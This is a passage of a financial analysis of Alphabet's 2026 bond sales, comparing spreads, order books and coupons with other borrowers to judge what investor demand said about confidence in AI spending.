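Lale Akoner, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, linked the demand to AI, saying of the planned 100-year bond that investors were willing to take "very long-dated risk tied to AI investment" (Kachwala, 2026, *Alphabet sells bonds worth $20 billion to fund AI spending*). That would suggest buyers were confident the spending would pay off. But some may have wanted a scarce and very safe borrower, whatever it spent the money on. Insurers and pension funds may have wanted high yields for decades, and funds that follow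 a bond index may have bought because the index would include the new bonds.

A $100 billion order book is large enough to include all of these buyers. But the four readings imply different prices, so comparing Alphabet's pricing with that of other borrowers helps distinguish between them.

### What a bondholder gains and loses

A holder of $1,000 of the 2066 bonds receives $57.50 a year whether AI doubles Alphabet's profit or adds nothing. Any extra profit belongs to shareholders. An investor who keeps the bond to maturity loses money only if Alphabet as a whole cannot pay. If Alphabet spent $180 billion in 2026 and got nothing back, it would lose about 13 months of operating cash flow at the 2025 rate. Annual interest on the dollar bonds equals about 0.6% of 2025 operating cash flow.

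A rough calculation shows how little a buyer's opinion of AI needs to matter. Suppose Alphabet's chance of default is 0.02% a year if the AI spending pays off and 0.10% a year if it doesn't, and lenders lose 60% of their money in a default. These numbers are invented. With p for the chance that the spending pays off, the spread needed to cover expected losses is:

spread = 0.6 × [p × 0.02% + (1 − p) × 0.10%]

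A buyer who puts p at 80% needs 2.2 basis points, and one who is half as confident about AI, with p at 40%, needs 4.1. The 2066 bonds pay 95 basis points, so both might order them. A large order book for Alphabet's bonds is therefore weak evidence of the returns investors expected from AI.

The same disagreement matters far more for a company that depends on AI to pay its debts. If the two buyers put the risk of default at 0.5% and 3% a year, the first would need 60 basis points and the second 120.

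Bondholders can also lose money without a default if they have to sell after spreads widen. If the spread on the 2066 bonds rose by 70 basis points and Treasury yields stayed the same, the price would fall from 99.3 to about 89.4. Similarly, spreads on the bonds Oracle sold in September 2025 had widened by 60 to 80 basis points by February, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* (2026). A fund that publishes the value of its holdings every day may care more about this risk than about default in 2060.

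Share prices respond more directly to expected profits than demand for bonds does. Oracle's shares fell to a nine-month low despite its record order book, according to IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026). Part of the fall may reflect Oracle's plan to issue up to $20 billion of new shares, which dilutes existing shareholders but protects lenders. Shareholders and bondholders can therefore react to the same plan in opposite ways even if they agree about AI.

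### Similar cover ratios, very different spreads

Orders for Oracle's bonds peaked at 5.2 times the amount sold, almost the same ratio as Alphabet's a week later, but the two companies' spreads were very different. Oracle's spread figures come from Informa Connect's *Big Volume From a Thin Calendar* (2026).

| Years | Oracle, 2 February | Alphabet, 9 February | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95 | 27 | 68 |
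| 5 | 115 | 43 | 72 |
| 7 | 130 | 53 | 77 |
| 10 | 145 | 63 | 82 |
| 20 | 170 | 75 | 95 |
| 30 | 180 | 83 | 97 |
| 40 | 195 | 95 | 100 |

Oracle's lower credit rating explains only part of the difference. The bond investor TwentyFour Asset Management put the average spread on US bonds rated BBB at about 95 basis points. That means about 32 points of the 82-point gap at ten years separate Alphabet from an average BBB company, and the other 50 separate that company from Oracle. This split is approximate because the BBB average covers bonds of many maturities. TwentyFour attributed Oracle's extra spread to uncertainty about AI and about how much more debt was coming.

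GE Vernova, which makes power-generation and grid equipment, sold bonds on the same day as Oracle. S&P rated both companies BBB, although GE Vernova's outlook was positive and Oracle's negative. GE Vernova paid a spread of 65 basis points on its ten-year bonds, 80 less than Oracle and only 2 more than Alphabet, whose S&P rating was seven notches higher.

Investors do not seem to have been eager for AI debt as such, since Oracle could not borrow cheaply. Oracle's ability to repay depended much more on AI than Alphabet's did, so its spread is the better measure of confidence in AI. It had a $300 billion contract to supply computing to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and IFR put its debts at almost $133 billion after the sale. Its spread was high in early February and kept rising. By 27 February, the spread on its 40-year bonds had reached 240 basis points and their price had fallen to 97.3,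 according to a table of new bonds by the broker ADMISI (2026). Alphabet's 40-year spread had risen only from 95 to 98 basis points.

### Borrowers with no AI story

Thermo Fisher paid only 7 basis points more than Alphabet to borrow for ten years, although Moody's rated it three notches lower and S&P rated it five notches lower. Three other borrowers help show how small the saving from better ratings was. The spreads come from ADMISI and MNI, and the ratings are S&P's.

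| | Alphabet | Visa | Abbott | Disney | Thermo Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | AA+ | AA- | AA- | A | A- |
| Date in February | 9 | 3 | 23 | 10 | 9 |
| Total sale ($ billion) | 20 | 3 | 20 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 3-year spread | 27 | 20 | 30 | 28 | none sold |
| 5-year spread | 43 | 30 | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| 10-year spread | 63 | 45 | 65 | 58 | 70 |
| 30-year spread | 83 | none sold | 80 | none sold | none sold |
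| 40-year spread | 95 | none sold | 90 | none sold | none sold |

Alphabet had to pay more than its rating alone would suggest. Visa had lower ratings but paid 18 basis points less on ten-year debt. Visa paid 25 basis points less than Thermo Fisher, while Alphabet paid 7 less. Even Disney, rated four notches below Alphabet by S&P, borrowed more cheaply at five and ten years. Investors who wanted only a very safe company could have found one on any of these dates.

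The simplest explanation for the extra 18 basis points is that any company borrowing $20 billion in one day has to pay more, whether or not it spends the money on AI. Abbott, a medical products company, also borrowed $20 billion, and its spreads were within 3 basis points of Alphabet's at every maturity up to ten years. However, S&P was considering a downgrade of Abbott, which probably raised its borrowing costs a little.

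This explanation fits the longest maturities less well. Abbott paid less than Alphabet on 30- and 40-year bonds despite its weaker rating. By 27 February, Alphabet's 40-year bonds also had a spread about a basis point wider than those of AbbVie, a drug company that S&P rated five notches lower. Investors probably expected Alphabet to sell more long bonds soon, and some may have worried about how the company would be doing in 2066, but these prices cannot be used to separate the two concerns.

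Abbott's orders were about 2.4 times the amount sold, well below every estimate of Alphabet's final book. That is some evidence of wider interest in Alphabet's bonds. But Alphabet did not get noticeably better terms than Abbott, perhaps because many of the extra orders came from investors who would have withdrawn at a lower spread.

Alphabet's earlier borrowing is the clearest evidence against scarcity as an explanation for the demand. In spring 2025, weeks after new US tariffs had disrupted the market, it sold 40-year bonds at a spread of 70 basis points, according to The Edge Singapore. In February 2026 it paid 95 basis points for the same maturity, although spreads in general were close to their lowest in decades. Its long-term debt had grown more than fourfold during 2025, so its bonds were no longer rare. Investors were willing to lend it much more than before, but at a wider spread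 over US Treasuries.

Alphabet's shorter bonds strengthened over a few weeks of trading. By 27 February, its ten-year spread had narrowed to 61 basis points while Visa's had widened to 55, reducing the gap between them from 18 basis points to about 6. Investors did value Alphabet's credit quality, then, but had little reason to pay extra for scarcity.

### Software companies and suppliers

Investors also worried about companies that AI might hurt. Software shares had just fallen sharply after a release by the AI company Anthropic, and Karthik Nandyal, co-founder of CredCore, told Reuters that AI had "eaten in to cash flows of software companies". He said lenders were having to reconsider prices they had set only a year earlier. CredCore sells an AI tool for credit investors, so it benefits from that view.

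Some of this worry reached the bond market. Concentrix, which runs customer service for other companies and is classed by ADMISI as a software business, sold three-year bonds on 12 February at a spread of 300 basis points. By 27 February the spread was 344. The spread on bonds from Sage, a British accounting software company, rose from 131 to 142 in nine days. The average increase among bonds in ADMISI's table whose spreads widened was 7 basis points. Two examples are not enough to prove that AI was the cause, especially as orders for Concentrix's bonds were only 1.5 times the amount sold.

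Suppliers to the AI building programme found it much easier to borrow. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, sold $2.1 billion of bonds on 23 February, and orders for each tranche were 8 to 12 times its size. S&P rated Vertiv one notch below Oracle, but Vertiv paid a spread of 85 basis points on its ten-year bonds, against Oracle's 145. Vertiv's sale was far smaller, which explains some of the difference.

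Together these prices suggest that investors expected AI to take business from some software companies and to bring equipment makers orders for several years. Both could happen even if the data centres themselves earned a poor return. Canal and railway builders often lost money on projects that ruined their older competitors, while the companies that supplied the bricks and rails still got paid.

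TwentyFour similarly said it preferred lending to infrastructure and data centres over borrowers whose debts depended directly on the success of AI models. It is only one investor, but the prices are more consistent with its preference than with a general enthusiasm for AI debt.

### Buyers who needed long bonds

Pension funds and insurers were important buyers of Alphabet's longest sterling bonds. ADMISI lists orders of 3.5 times the amount sold for the 15-year sterling bonds, 5.7 times for the 32-year and 9.8 times for the 100-year. Demand was therefore strongest for the 100-year bonds, which only investors with very long commitments have much reason to buy. Martin and Vossos (2026) wrote in *Alphabet set to raise almost US$32 bil debt in intense AI race* that the range of maturities offered something to every kind of investor, from hedge funds to pension funds.

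Pension funds' demand for long-term income explains less of the dollar sale. Bonds of ten years or less raised $12.75 billion of the $20 billion, and a pension fund looking for 30-year income would have little use for most of them. There is also no published breakdown of the dollar orders by tranche to test this explanation against.

Oracle's order book does have a split by maturity, which suggests that buyers of long bonds cared about the spread as well as the yield. The bookrunners cut every fixed-rate tranche by 30 basis points from the initial price talk. Orders then fell from their peak by about 1% for the three-year bonds, 32% for the 20-year bonds and 27% for the 40-year bonds. Some investors may have moved their orders between tranches. But if insurers had simply wanted a high yield for decades, cutting a yield of about 7% by 0.3 percentage points should not have driven so many away.

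Treasury yields made up about five-sixths of the yield on Alphabet's 2066 bonds. That part of the attraction for a yield-seeking insurer would have been there if Alphabet had never built a data centre. Such buyers still have to believe that the company will survive. In November 2026 they were still moving towards technology companies' debt, according to Baird-Remba (2026), in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?*

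### Funds that follow an index

A bond index is a list of bonds used to measure how a market performs. Most indexes weight each borrower by its share of all the debt in the market, so a company's weight grows when it borrows more. Index funds try to copy the list, so their managers must buy more of the company's bonds whatever they think of its plans.

Alphabet's sterling sale was so large that it would noticeably change the sterling index, which Jack Daley, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour, gave as a reason to expect strong demand for the bonds, according to Gulf Times (2026). The effect was much smaller in dollars. The Star put the US investment-grade market at roughly $8 trillion, so Alphabet's $20 billion sale was about 0.25% of it. A $10 billion fund that copied the whole market would need about $25 million of the new bonds.

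Demand from index funds cannot account for $100 billion of orders. Even if these funds owned half of the market and bought their full share on the first day, they would need only $10 billion of Alphabet's bonds. Many can also wait, since indexes usually add new bonds at the end of the month. US investment-grade bond funds also took in only $4.3 billion of new money in the week to 11 February, according to BondbloX (2026), while companies sold $40.3 billion of investment-grade bonds.

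The index also influences managers who choose their own bonds, because clients judge them against it. A manager who owns no Alphabet debt will do worse than the index if Alphabet's bonds do well. This probably led some managers with no strong opinion about the company to place orders.

Such buying does not protect a borrower from wider spreads. Before its February sale, Oracle had about $95 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's US investment-grade index, more than any other non-financial company. One portfolio manager complained to IFR that there was so much Oracle debt that "everyone owns it". Investors who already hold as much as they want may demand a higher yield to buy more.

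### How much debt did forecasters expect?

In February, banks expected the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, to borrow much more. The forecasts below, in billions of dollars, appeared in Reuters, The Star and TwentyFour's article, and in The Star's *Alphabet taps global markets in AI arms race* (2026).

| Source | What it counted | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| BofA | US corporate bonds of five hyperscalers | 121 | not given |
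| Morgan Stanley | Hyperscaler borrowing | 165 | 400 |
| BofA survey | Hyperscaler debt sales | not given | about 190 |
| JPMorgan | AI and data centre deals | not given | about 300 |
| Barclays | All US corporate bonds | about 2,200 | 2,460 |
| Morgan Stanley | US investment-grade bonds | not given | 2,250 |

Barclays forecast growth of 11.8%, which gives the 2025 figure in its row. JPMorgan expected about $300 billion every year for five years.

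The totals for 2025 differ because the sources counted different periods and currencies. Bloomberg counted about $93 billion of US investment-grade bonds from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle for the whole year. Hoffman and Laniyan's *US IG Wrap* counted $88 billion from the same four companies between September and mid-November alone. The companies' four big dollar sales that autumn add up to $80.5 billion, and Alphabet's €6.5 billion sale, which Bloomberg's count leaves out, brings the total to about $88 billion.

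BofA's $121 billion adds Microsoft to those four companies, so the other $28 billion must come from Microsoft or a broader definition of which bonds count. Morgan Stanley's $165 billion is broader still and probably includes other currencies or other kinds of debt. Mixing these totals gives misleading growth rates. Borrowing of $400 billion would be 2.4 times Morgan Stanley's own figure for 2025, but 3.3 times BofA's.

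Most of these forecasters also earn fees from selling bonds. BofA and JPMorgan were lead banks on Alphabet's dollar sale, and Barclays worked on the sterling one. The banks would earn $1.6 billion on $400 billion of sales at a fee of 0.4%, the rate for Alphabet's ten-year bonds in 2020. A high forecast can help a bank persuade companies to borrow before their rivals do, but it can also frighten bond buyers, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Strategists at Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan predicted wider spreads, which is unlikely to encourage investors to buy.

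### What did the sceptics say?

The most common objection in February was that there would be too many bonds. Vishwas Patkar of Morgan Stanley expected corporate bonds to do badly, as in 1997–98 or 2005, but did not expect the wave of defaults that ends a credit boom. Andrea Seminara, chief executive of the hedge fund Redhedge, predicted that hyperscalers would keep selling bonds in large amounts.

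BofA replied that investors had already allowed for up to $300 billion of hyperscaler bonds, so only a much larger amount would do harm, according to Fortune (2026). It noted that Meta's bonds had gained slightly after Oracle's sale. The argument was reasonable if borrowing stayed within $300 billion, but Morgan Stanley was already forecasting $400 billion. BofA had also just helped to sell Oracle's bonds and was about to help sell Alphabet's.

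Oracle met the objection by promising to sell no more bonds in 2026. TwentyFour reported that spreads on its existing bonds narrowed by about 30 basis points after the announcement, so investors valued a limit on its borrowing. Alphabet instead borrowed in three currencies, which reduced the pressure on dollar investors without limiting the total amount it borrowed. By September investors were cautious about AI borrowers but were bidding keenly for others, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026).

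Another worry was concentration. Bloomberg's four companies accounted for about 6% of US investment-grade bond sales in 2025. If hyperscalers borrowed $400 billion in a $2.25 trillion market, their share would be about 18%, although some of that borrowing might happen outside that market. Owning bonds from all of them would protect an investor less than it might appear to, because one disappointment about AI could widen all their spreads at once. Andrew Dassori of Wavelength Capital called the companies' move from saving to heavy borrowing "a major transition" for the risks of US corporate bonds.

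The usual reply was that these companies had strong balance sheets and solid earnings. That is a good answer for Alphabet, which could still have repaid all its bonds from savings, but a weaker one for Oracle. The DESK's *Investor Demand* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley's own analysts expected Oracle's bonds to do well at first but remained cautious about the longer term because the company still had years of expensive building ahead.

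Alex Ralph, who helps manage a bond fund at Nedgroup Investments, objected to the 100-year bond. Ralph could not justify lending for so long to most companies, least of all one in such a fast-changing industry, and added that 100-year bonds tend to appear at the top of a market. Motorola issued its 100-year bond in 1997, almost three years before technology shares peaked, so it would have been a poor signal of when to sell. The industry's pace of change is a better argument. Daley replied that Europe could absorb the bonds, which addresses whether there were enough buyers but not whether they were right to lend for a century.

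## Did the appetite last through 2026?

Investors were still lending to Alphabet in November 2026, but they charged it more. Its August dollar bond sale drew slightly more orders than February's, but Alphabet paid a spread of 130 basis points on its 40-year bonds, up from 95 in February. By early November, one of the February bonds was trading more than 4% below its issue price.

### March to June

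Amazon's dollar bond sale in March was larger than Alphabet's in February and drew about $126 billion of orders, just short of Oracle's record. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, puts Amazon's dollar bonds for the year at $63 billion. Amazon sold $25 billion of those in July, so the March sale must have been about $38 billion, with a cover ratio of about 3.3. That ratio is well below Alphabet's, although investors offered Amazon more money.

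Few people in the market thought the borrowing was nearly over. John Servidea of JPMorgan, which led the Amazon sale, said it was realistic to expect more, Tracy reported for Reuters. BofA's analysts raised their forecast of new hyperscaler debt in 2026 from $140 billion to $175 billion.

Alphabet turned to other currencies in May, completing bond sales of €9 billion and C$8.5 billion on 11 May and ¥576.5 billion on 21 May. Its filings misstate two of these totals. Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on the euro and Canadian bonds gives C$9.5 billion, but the four Canadian tranches it lists add up to C$8.5 billion, the figure also given in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026). Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on the yen bonds gives ¥576.9 billion, but the seven tranches add up to ¥576.5 billion.

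Alphabet used the new markets for different maturities. About 80% of the yen it raised came from bonds of seven years or less, and the average coupon across the yen sale was only 2.65%. In Canada, the 30-year tranche was the largest of the four.

In June Alphabet sold shares as well. The usual figure of nearly $85 billion is larger than the amount it raised at once. Alphabet described four parts in its prospectus:

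- $18 billion of ordinary shares
- $16.75 billion of preferred shares, which pay 6.25% a year and turn into ordinary shares after about three years
- $10 billion of shares for Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company long run by Warren Buffett
- a programme to sell up to $40 billion of shares gradually, mainly to change how Alphabet handles the tax on employees' share awards

The first three parts come to $44.75 billion. The banks then used their options to buy more, which raised immediate sales to $50 billion and the headline total to $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026).

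The share sale helped bondholders, because shareholders are paid last if a company fails. Alphabet said that some of the money would go to AI infrastructure, whereas it said only that the money from its February and August dollar bonds would be used for general corporate purposes.

### The July sell-off

Amazon returned to the dollar market on 7 July with a $25 billion bond sale that BofA called a "surprise". The company had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds. BofA judged the sale's overall performance the weakest for a hyperscaler since Meta's in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

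Investors who already owned Amazon's debt lost money too. Sage Advisory, an investment firm, estimated that the sale added about 20 basis points to the spread on a 30-year bond Amazon had issued earlier in the year, Reuters reported (Murugaboopathy, 2026).

SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, sold $25 billion of bonds on 23 June. By 21 July its 30-year bonds had fallen from 99.5 to about 89.7, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. Long Treasury bonds had also been falling since the United States resumed its war with Iran in early June, but GlobalCapital doubted that this was the main cause of the drop in SpaceX's bonds, because Amazon's long bonds should then have fallen about as far.

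Later in July Alphabet raised its capital spending plan for 2026 to as much as $205 billion and reported its first negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004. If it spent $205 billion, its operating cash flow would have to grow by 24% over the year for free cash flow to break even, compared with 9% in February at the midpoint of the original plan. The new plan helped set off a fall in technology bonds, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026). A $12.5 billion bond sale for a Meta data centre in Texas then met weak demand, according to Outlook Business' *Alphabet is seeking to raise up to $25 billion*.

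Murugaboopathy found that, of 91 hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026 with comparable prices, 78 had higher yields on 28 July than when they were sold. The median rise was about 22 basis points. Some of that rise came from higher Treasury yields, so it overstates the loss of confidence in the companies.

Spreads on new bonds give a cleaner comparison. The median spread for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together rose from 30 basis points in 2025 to 40 in 2026 on bonds of two to four years, and from 108.5 to 118 on bonds longer than 20 years. These medians still depend on which company borrowed most in each year, because Oracle pays a much higher spread than Alphabet.

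### Did cover ratios fall from five to two?

The cover ratio for hyperscaler bonds fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July, according to a note of 15 July by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo (2026). This statistic, which Reuters and Fortune repeated, suggested more strongly than any other that demand had collapsed. Apollo lends privately to companies, so it would benefit if borrowers found the public bond market harder to use.

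The February figure is consistent with the reported peaks of 5.2 for Oracle and just over 5 for Alphabet. The July figure covers only the first half of the month, when Amazon's was the only big sale. Apollo was therefore largely comparing Oracle and Alphabet in February with Amazon in July.

Comparing Amazon's March and July sales is fairer, but reports disagree about how far its cover ratio fell. Research reports cited by Murugaboopathy give 3.4 for March and 1.6 for July, while Fortune gives 3.2 and 2.5. The research reports have the higher figure for March but the lower one for July, so one source using peak orders and the other final orders would not explain the disagreement. Orders for the July sale could have been anywhere from $40 billion to about $63 billion.

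Demand for Amazon's bonds fell more than demand in the wider market. The ratio for investment-grade bonds overall fell by only about half a point, according to Fortune (2026).

It is less clear that demand for hyperscaler bonds as a group was falling. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand*, a research note from the US bank, tracked orders for hyperscaler bonds of 20 years and longer. Orders for Amazon's bonds fell as low as 1.4 times the amount sold in July, but demand for the other companies' bonds held up well all year. BNY acknowledged that the trend would look different if the same companies had borrowed in a different sequence. That objection applies even more to Apollo's comparison, which ended with Amazon's sale. A month later, orders for Alphabet's August bonds peaked at 4.6 times the amount sold.

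### February and August compared

On 6 August Alphabet sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in ten tranches. Seven are fixed-rate bonds that mature in the same years as February's, so the two sales can be compared directly. The sizes (in billions of dollars) and coupons come from Cleary Gottlieb.

| Matures | February size | February coupon | August size | August coupon | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
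| 2028 | none | none | 1.25 | 4.500% | |
| 2029 | 2.50 | 3.700% | 2.00 | 4.625% | 0.925 |
| 2031 | 3.00 | 4.100% | 3.50 | 4.875% | 0.775 |
| 2033 | 3.00 | 4.400% | 2.50 | 5.200% | 0.800 |
| 2036 | 4.25 | 4.800% | 4.50 | 5.450% | 0.650 |
| 2046 | 1.50 | 5.500% | 3.00 | 6.250% | 0.750 |
| 2056 | 4.00 | 5.650% | 4.50 | 6.375% | 0.725 |
| 2066 | 1.75 | 5.750% | 2.50 | 6.500% | 0.750 |
| 2028 and 2029, floating rate | none | none | 1.25 | varies | |

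Alphabet pays $961 million a year in interest on February's seven tranches. At August's coupons, it would have paid $1,112 million, about $151 million more. The average maturity was just over 15 years in both sales, so Alphabet did not raise the August money by selling shorter bonds.

The 40-year coupon rose by 75 basis points, 35 from the wider spread and roughly 40 from higher Treasury yields. A little over half of the increase would therefore have affected almost any borrower, though the part specific to Alphabet was still large.

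### Why similar order books led to different prices

Orders for Alphabet's August bond sale peaked at about $115 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Channel Insider's *Alphabet Prices $25B Bond Sale as AI Infrastructure Spending Climbs*. That was about 15% more than the $100 billion reported in February.

The spread on the 40-year bonds was 35 basis points higher in August than in February, though. In February the bookrunners opened at about 120 basis points and finished at 95. In August they opened at about 155 and finished at 130, again a cut of 25 basis points.

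| | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sold ($ billion) | 20 | 25 |
| Peak orders ($ billion) | over 100 | about 115 |
| Peak cover ratio | over 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Initial talk, 40-year bonds | about 120 | about 155 |
| Final spread, 40-year bonds | 95 | 130 |

A rough estimate puts the two books on the same footing. At the average rate that Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao measured, 0.79% of orders lost per basis point, opening at 120 basis points would have reduced August's book to about $83 billion:

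115 × (1 − 0.0079 × 35) ≈ 83

That is 3.3 times the amount sold, about a third below February's ratio. The estimate applies the 40-year spread to the whole sale, and large bonds usually lose fewer orders than average, so the real decline may have been smaller. The estimate still shows how investors can place more orders than before and be less willing to lend at the old price.

The new-issue concession changed even more than the spread. Alphabet's bankers first offered up to 40 basis points more yield on the August bonds than its existing bonds paid, according to Outlook Business, which cited Bloomberg. BNY put the concession on the long bonds at more than 20 basis points. February's 30- and 40-year bonds had shown no sign of a concession. Twenty basis points on the $10 billion of August bonds maturing in 20 years or more costs Alphabet $20 million a year.

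BNY compared this with the concession of only about 5 basis points that Nvidia had paid in mid-June. Investors may have been as concerned about Alphabet selling more bonds as about default. A buyer who expects another sale in three months will want enough extra yield to cover the likely fall in price.

Alphabet tried to address that concern by telling investors, through its banks, that it planned to borrow in the US bond market twice a year, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg. The plan is not a term of the bonds and does not cover other currencies. Three weeks later Alphabet sold A$5.5 billion of bonds in its first Australian dollar sale, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). BNY gave the yield on the 20-year part as 6.98%, the highest Alphabet had ever paid on a bond.

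### What happened to February's buyers

The pricing formula for the 2066 bonds shows what 35 basis points of extra spread would do if Treasury yields had stayed the same. The yield rises from 5.794% to 6.144%, or 3.072% per half-year:

coupons: 2.875 × (1 − 0.0889) / 0.03072 = 85.27

final repayment: 100 × 0.0889 = 8.89

price: 85.27 + 8.89 = 94.16

The price falls from about 99.3 to 94.2. The loss of 5.2 points is equal to nearly 11 months of interest on the bond.

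That calculation assumes the spread on the February bonds widened all the way to the August level. It may not have, because the August spread included the concession. If the concession on the 40-year bonds was 20 basis points, the older ones were trading at a spread of about 110 before the sale, which gives a price of about 97. New bonds tend to widen the spreads on old ones, as Amazon's did in July, so the price of the February bonds was probably between the two estimates.

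Treasury yields had also risen, which made the actual loss larger. The February 2066 bonds would have been worth about 89.4 if they had to yield 6.5%, like the new ones, or about 92 if they yielded 20 basis points less. In either case, the drop in price would have been larger than the half-yearly coupon paid in August.

The rise in Treasury yields may be partly related to the hyperscalers' borrowing. BNY found that demand for long Treasury bonds had softened while the hyperscalers were borrowing record amounts. Banks had reduced their holdings of Treasuries by 12% and increased their holdings of investment-grade corporate bonds by 9%. Banks buy and sell these bonds partly to hedge, and BNY described the effect on Treasuries as modest.

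Investors paid 99.67 in February for the 2031 bonds, which pay 4.1%. On 2 November the bonds traded at around 95.43, according to *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026). With a little over four years left until the bonds mature, that price implies a yield of about 5.3%, compared with 4.17% at the sale.

The holder had also earned about 2.9 points of interest by then, so the total loss was around 1.3% of the money invested. That is small for a holder who plans to collect the full face value in 2031.

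Rising Treasury yields must explain much of this drop. If a wider spread alone had caused it, investors would have wanted a spread of about 156 basis points on a bond with four years left, more than they wanted on Alphabet's new 40-year bonds in August. The price shows that yields kept rising after the summer, since the August bonds due in 2031 had a coupon of only 4.875%.

### The split in September

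By September investors were treating AI companies differently from other borrowers. Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, told Reuters that bonds funding recent drug and insurance takeovers had needed little or no concession. Portfolio managers objected to the size and unpredictability of hyperscalers' borrowing, though they said they weren't worried about defaults. Some were rethinking how much of a portfolio one company's debt should take up.

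John Queen of Capital Group said in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* that he had seen bonds from hyperscaler-type companies with AA or A ratings trade like bonds rated BBB or BB. He expected spreads to stay wide because a company that hopes to earn 30% or more on its AI investments may not care about another 50 or 100 basis points of interest.

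Alphabet's numbers support Queen's point about incentives. An extra 100 basis points on the whole August sale would cost the company $250 million a year, about 0.1% of a $205 billion capital budget. That added cost is unlikely to slow its construction much, so investors have a reason to wait for a better deal.

Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, concluded that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' ability to repay their debts. He noted that the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, had risen for hyperscalers but stayed steady for banks. Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank thought such worries might be overblown, since most of the borrowers had low debt and rising earnings.

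Oversupply could also raise the price of these swaps. A fund that holds more Alphabet debt than it wants can buy default protection instead of selling bonds at a poor price, even if it considers a default very unlikely. The managers' account and the large concessions on new bonds both fit oversupply better than a reassessment of Alphabet's credit. But Alphabet was spending more than it earned by then, so some reassessment would have been reasonable.

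The bonds' long maturities made the supply harder to absorb. Of the debt hyperscalers issued in 2025 and 2026, 41% had a maturity of more than 15 years, compared with 16% for a broad index of US corporate bonds, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve*. Alphabet's August sale was typical, with 40% in bonds of 20 years or more.

### Alphabet's November sales

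Alphabet's shares fell almost 19% in October. On 29 October they had their largest one-day fall ever, which cut the company's market value by around $500 billion. Slow growth in search and the cost of AI disappointed investors. Free cash flow for the third quarter was −$9.1 billion, while analysts had expected about zero, according to The News International's *Alphabet raises $4.19 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026).

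The company's payment commitments on leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres, had also risen from $58.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $130.5 billion.

Four days after the share price fell, Alphabet returned to the euro market. It sought €6 billion in seven tranches of up to 19 years and received more than €17 billion of orders, a cover ratio of at least 2.8. Lenders clearly had not pulled back as shareholders had, though the ratio was well below that of the August dollar sale. Because the two markets and the opening prices differ so much, the lower ratio doesn't prove that demand had weakened since August.

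Early orders for Alphabet's first Hong Kong and Singapore dollar bonds came to about US$5 billion on 12 November, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026), a Reuters report. Many of the orders came from the banks arranging the sales, so demand may have been weaker than the total suggests.

| | Hong Kong dollars | Singapore dollars |
|---|---|---|
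| Minimum size under consideration | 8 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Early orders | over 24 billion | over 2.5 billion |
| Orders from the lead banks | 12.78 billion | 0.79 billion |
| Cover ratio with the banks' orders | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Cover ratio without them | 1.4 | 1.1 |

In the first few hours, more than half of the Hong Kong book came from firms with a direct interest in the sale's success, though a bank's order can be a real investment. The total alone does not show how much of the book came from such firms.

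On 19 November Alphabet priced C$6 billion of bonds in Canada, six months after its first sale there. It expected to keep about C$5.97 billion after the banks' fees.

Alphabet's ratings did not fall. The bonds it offered in Hong Kong and Singapore were due to receive Aa2 from Moody's and AA+ from S&P, the same grades as in February. An agency can worsen its outlook without changing the grade, as S&P did with Meta. TechCentral.ie reported on 3 November that S&P had cut that outlook to negative because of high AI spending.

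### Borrowing compared with February's forecasts

The totals for 2026 differ because they cover different currencies. Murugaboopathy counted $194 billion of bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle up to 7 July, 79% more than in all of 2025. The fund manager Vanguard counted only $132 billion up to 31 July, even though it included Microsoft, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*.

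Brill's figures, published on 30 November, help to reconcile them. They are in billions of dollars.

| | Dollar bonds | Other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | about 36 | 99 |
| Alphabet | 45 | about 35 | 80 |
| Meta | 25 | none listed | 25 |
| Oracle | 25 | none listed | 25 |
| **Total** | **158** | **about 71** | **229** |

Vanguard's $132 billion plus Alphabet's $25 billion in August comes to $157 billion, almost exactly Brill's dollar total. So Vanguard probably counted only dollar bonds, and the $194 billion must include other currencies.

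Brill's total for Alphabet also seems to stop before November. The company borrowed just over $50 billion in the first half of the year and about $29 billion in August, bringing its total to about $80 billion. The euro and Canadian sales in November added about $11 billion. That brings Alphabet to more than $90 billion for the year and the four companies to at least $240 billion. Alphabet sold all $45 billion of the year's dollar bonds in February and August, so its two-sales-a-year plan had held up to that point.

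The broad forecasts made in February are hard to judge because the banks counted different things. The four companies' bond sales exceeded the $190 billion in BofA's survey only if bonds in all currencies are counted, not just those in dollars. They were far below Morgan Stanley's $400 billion, though that forecast covered all hyperscaler borrowing. The companies also raised large sums through separate entities that do not appear on their balance sheets, such as the one for Meta's data centre in Texas.

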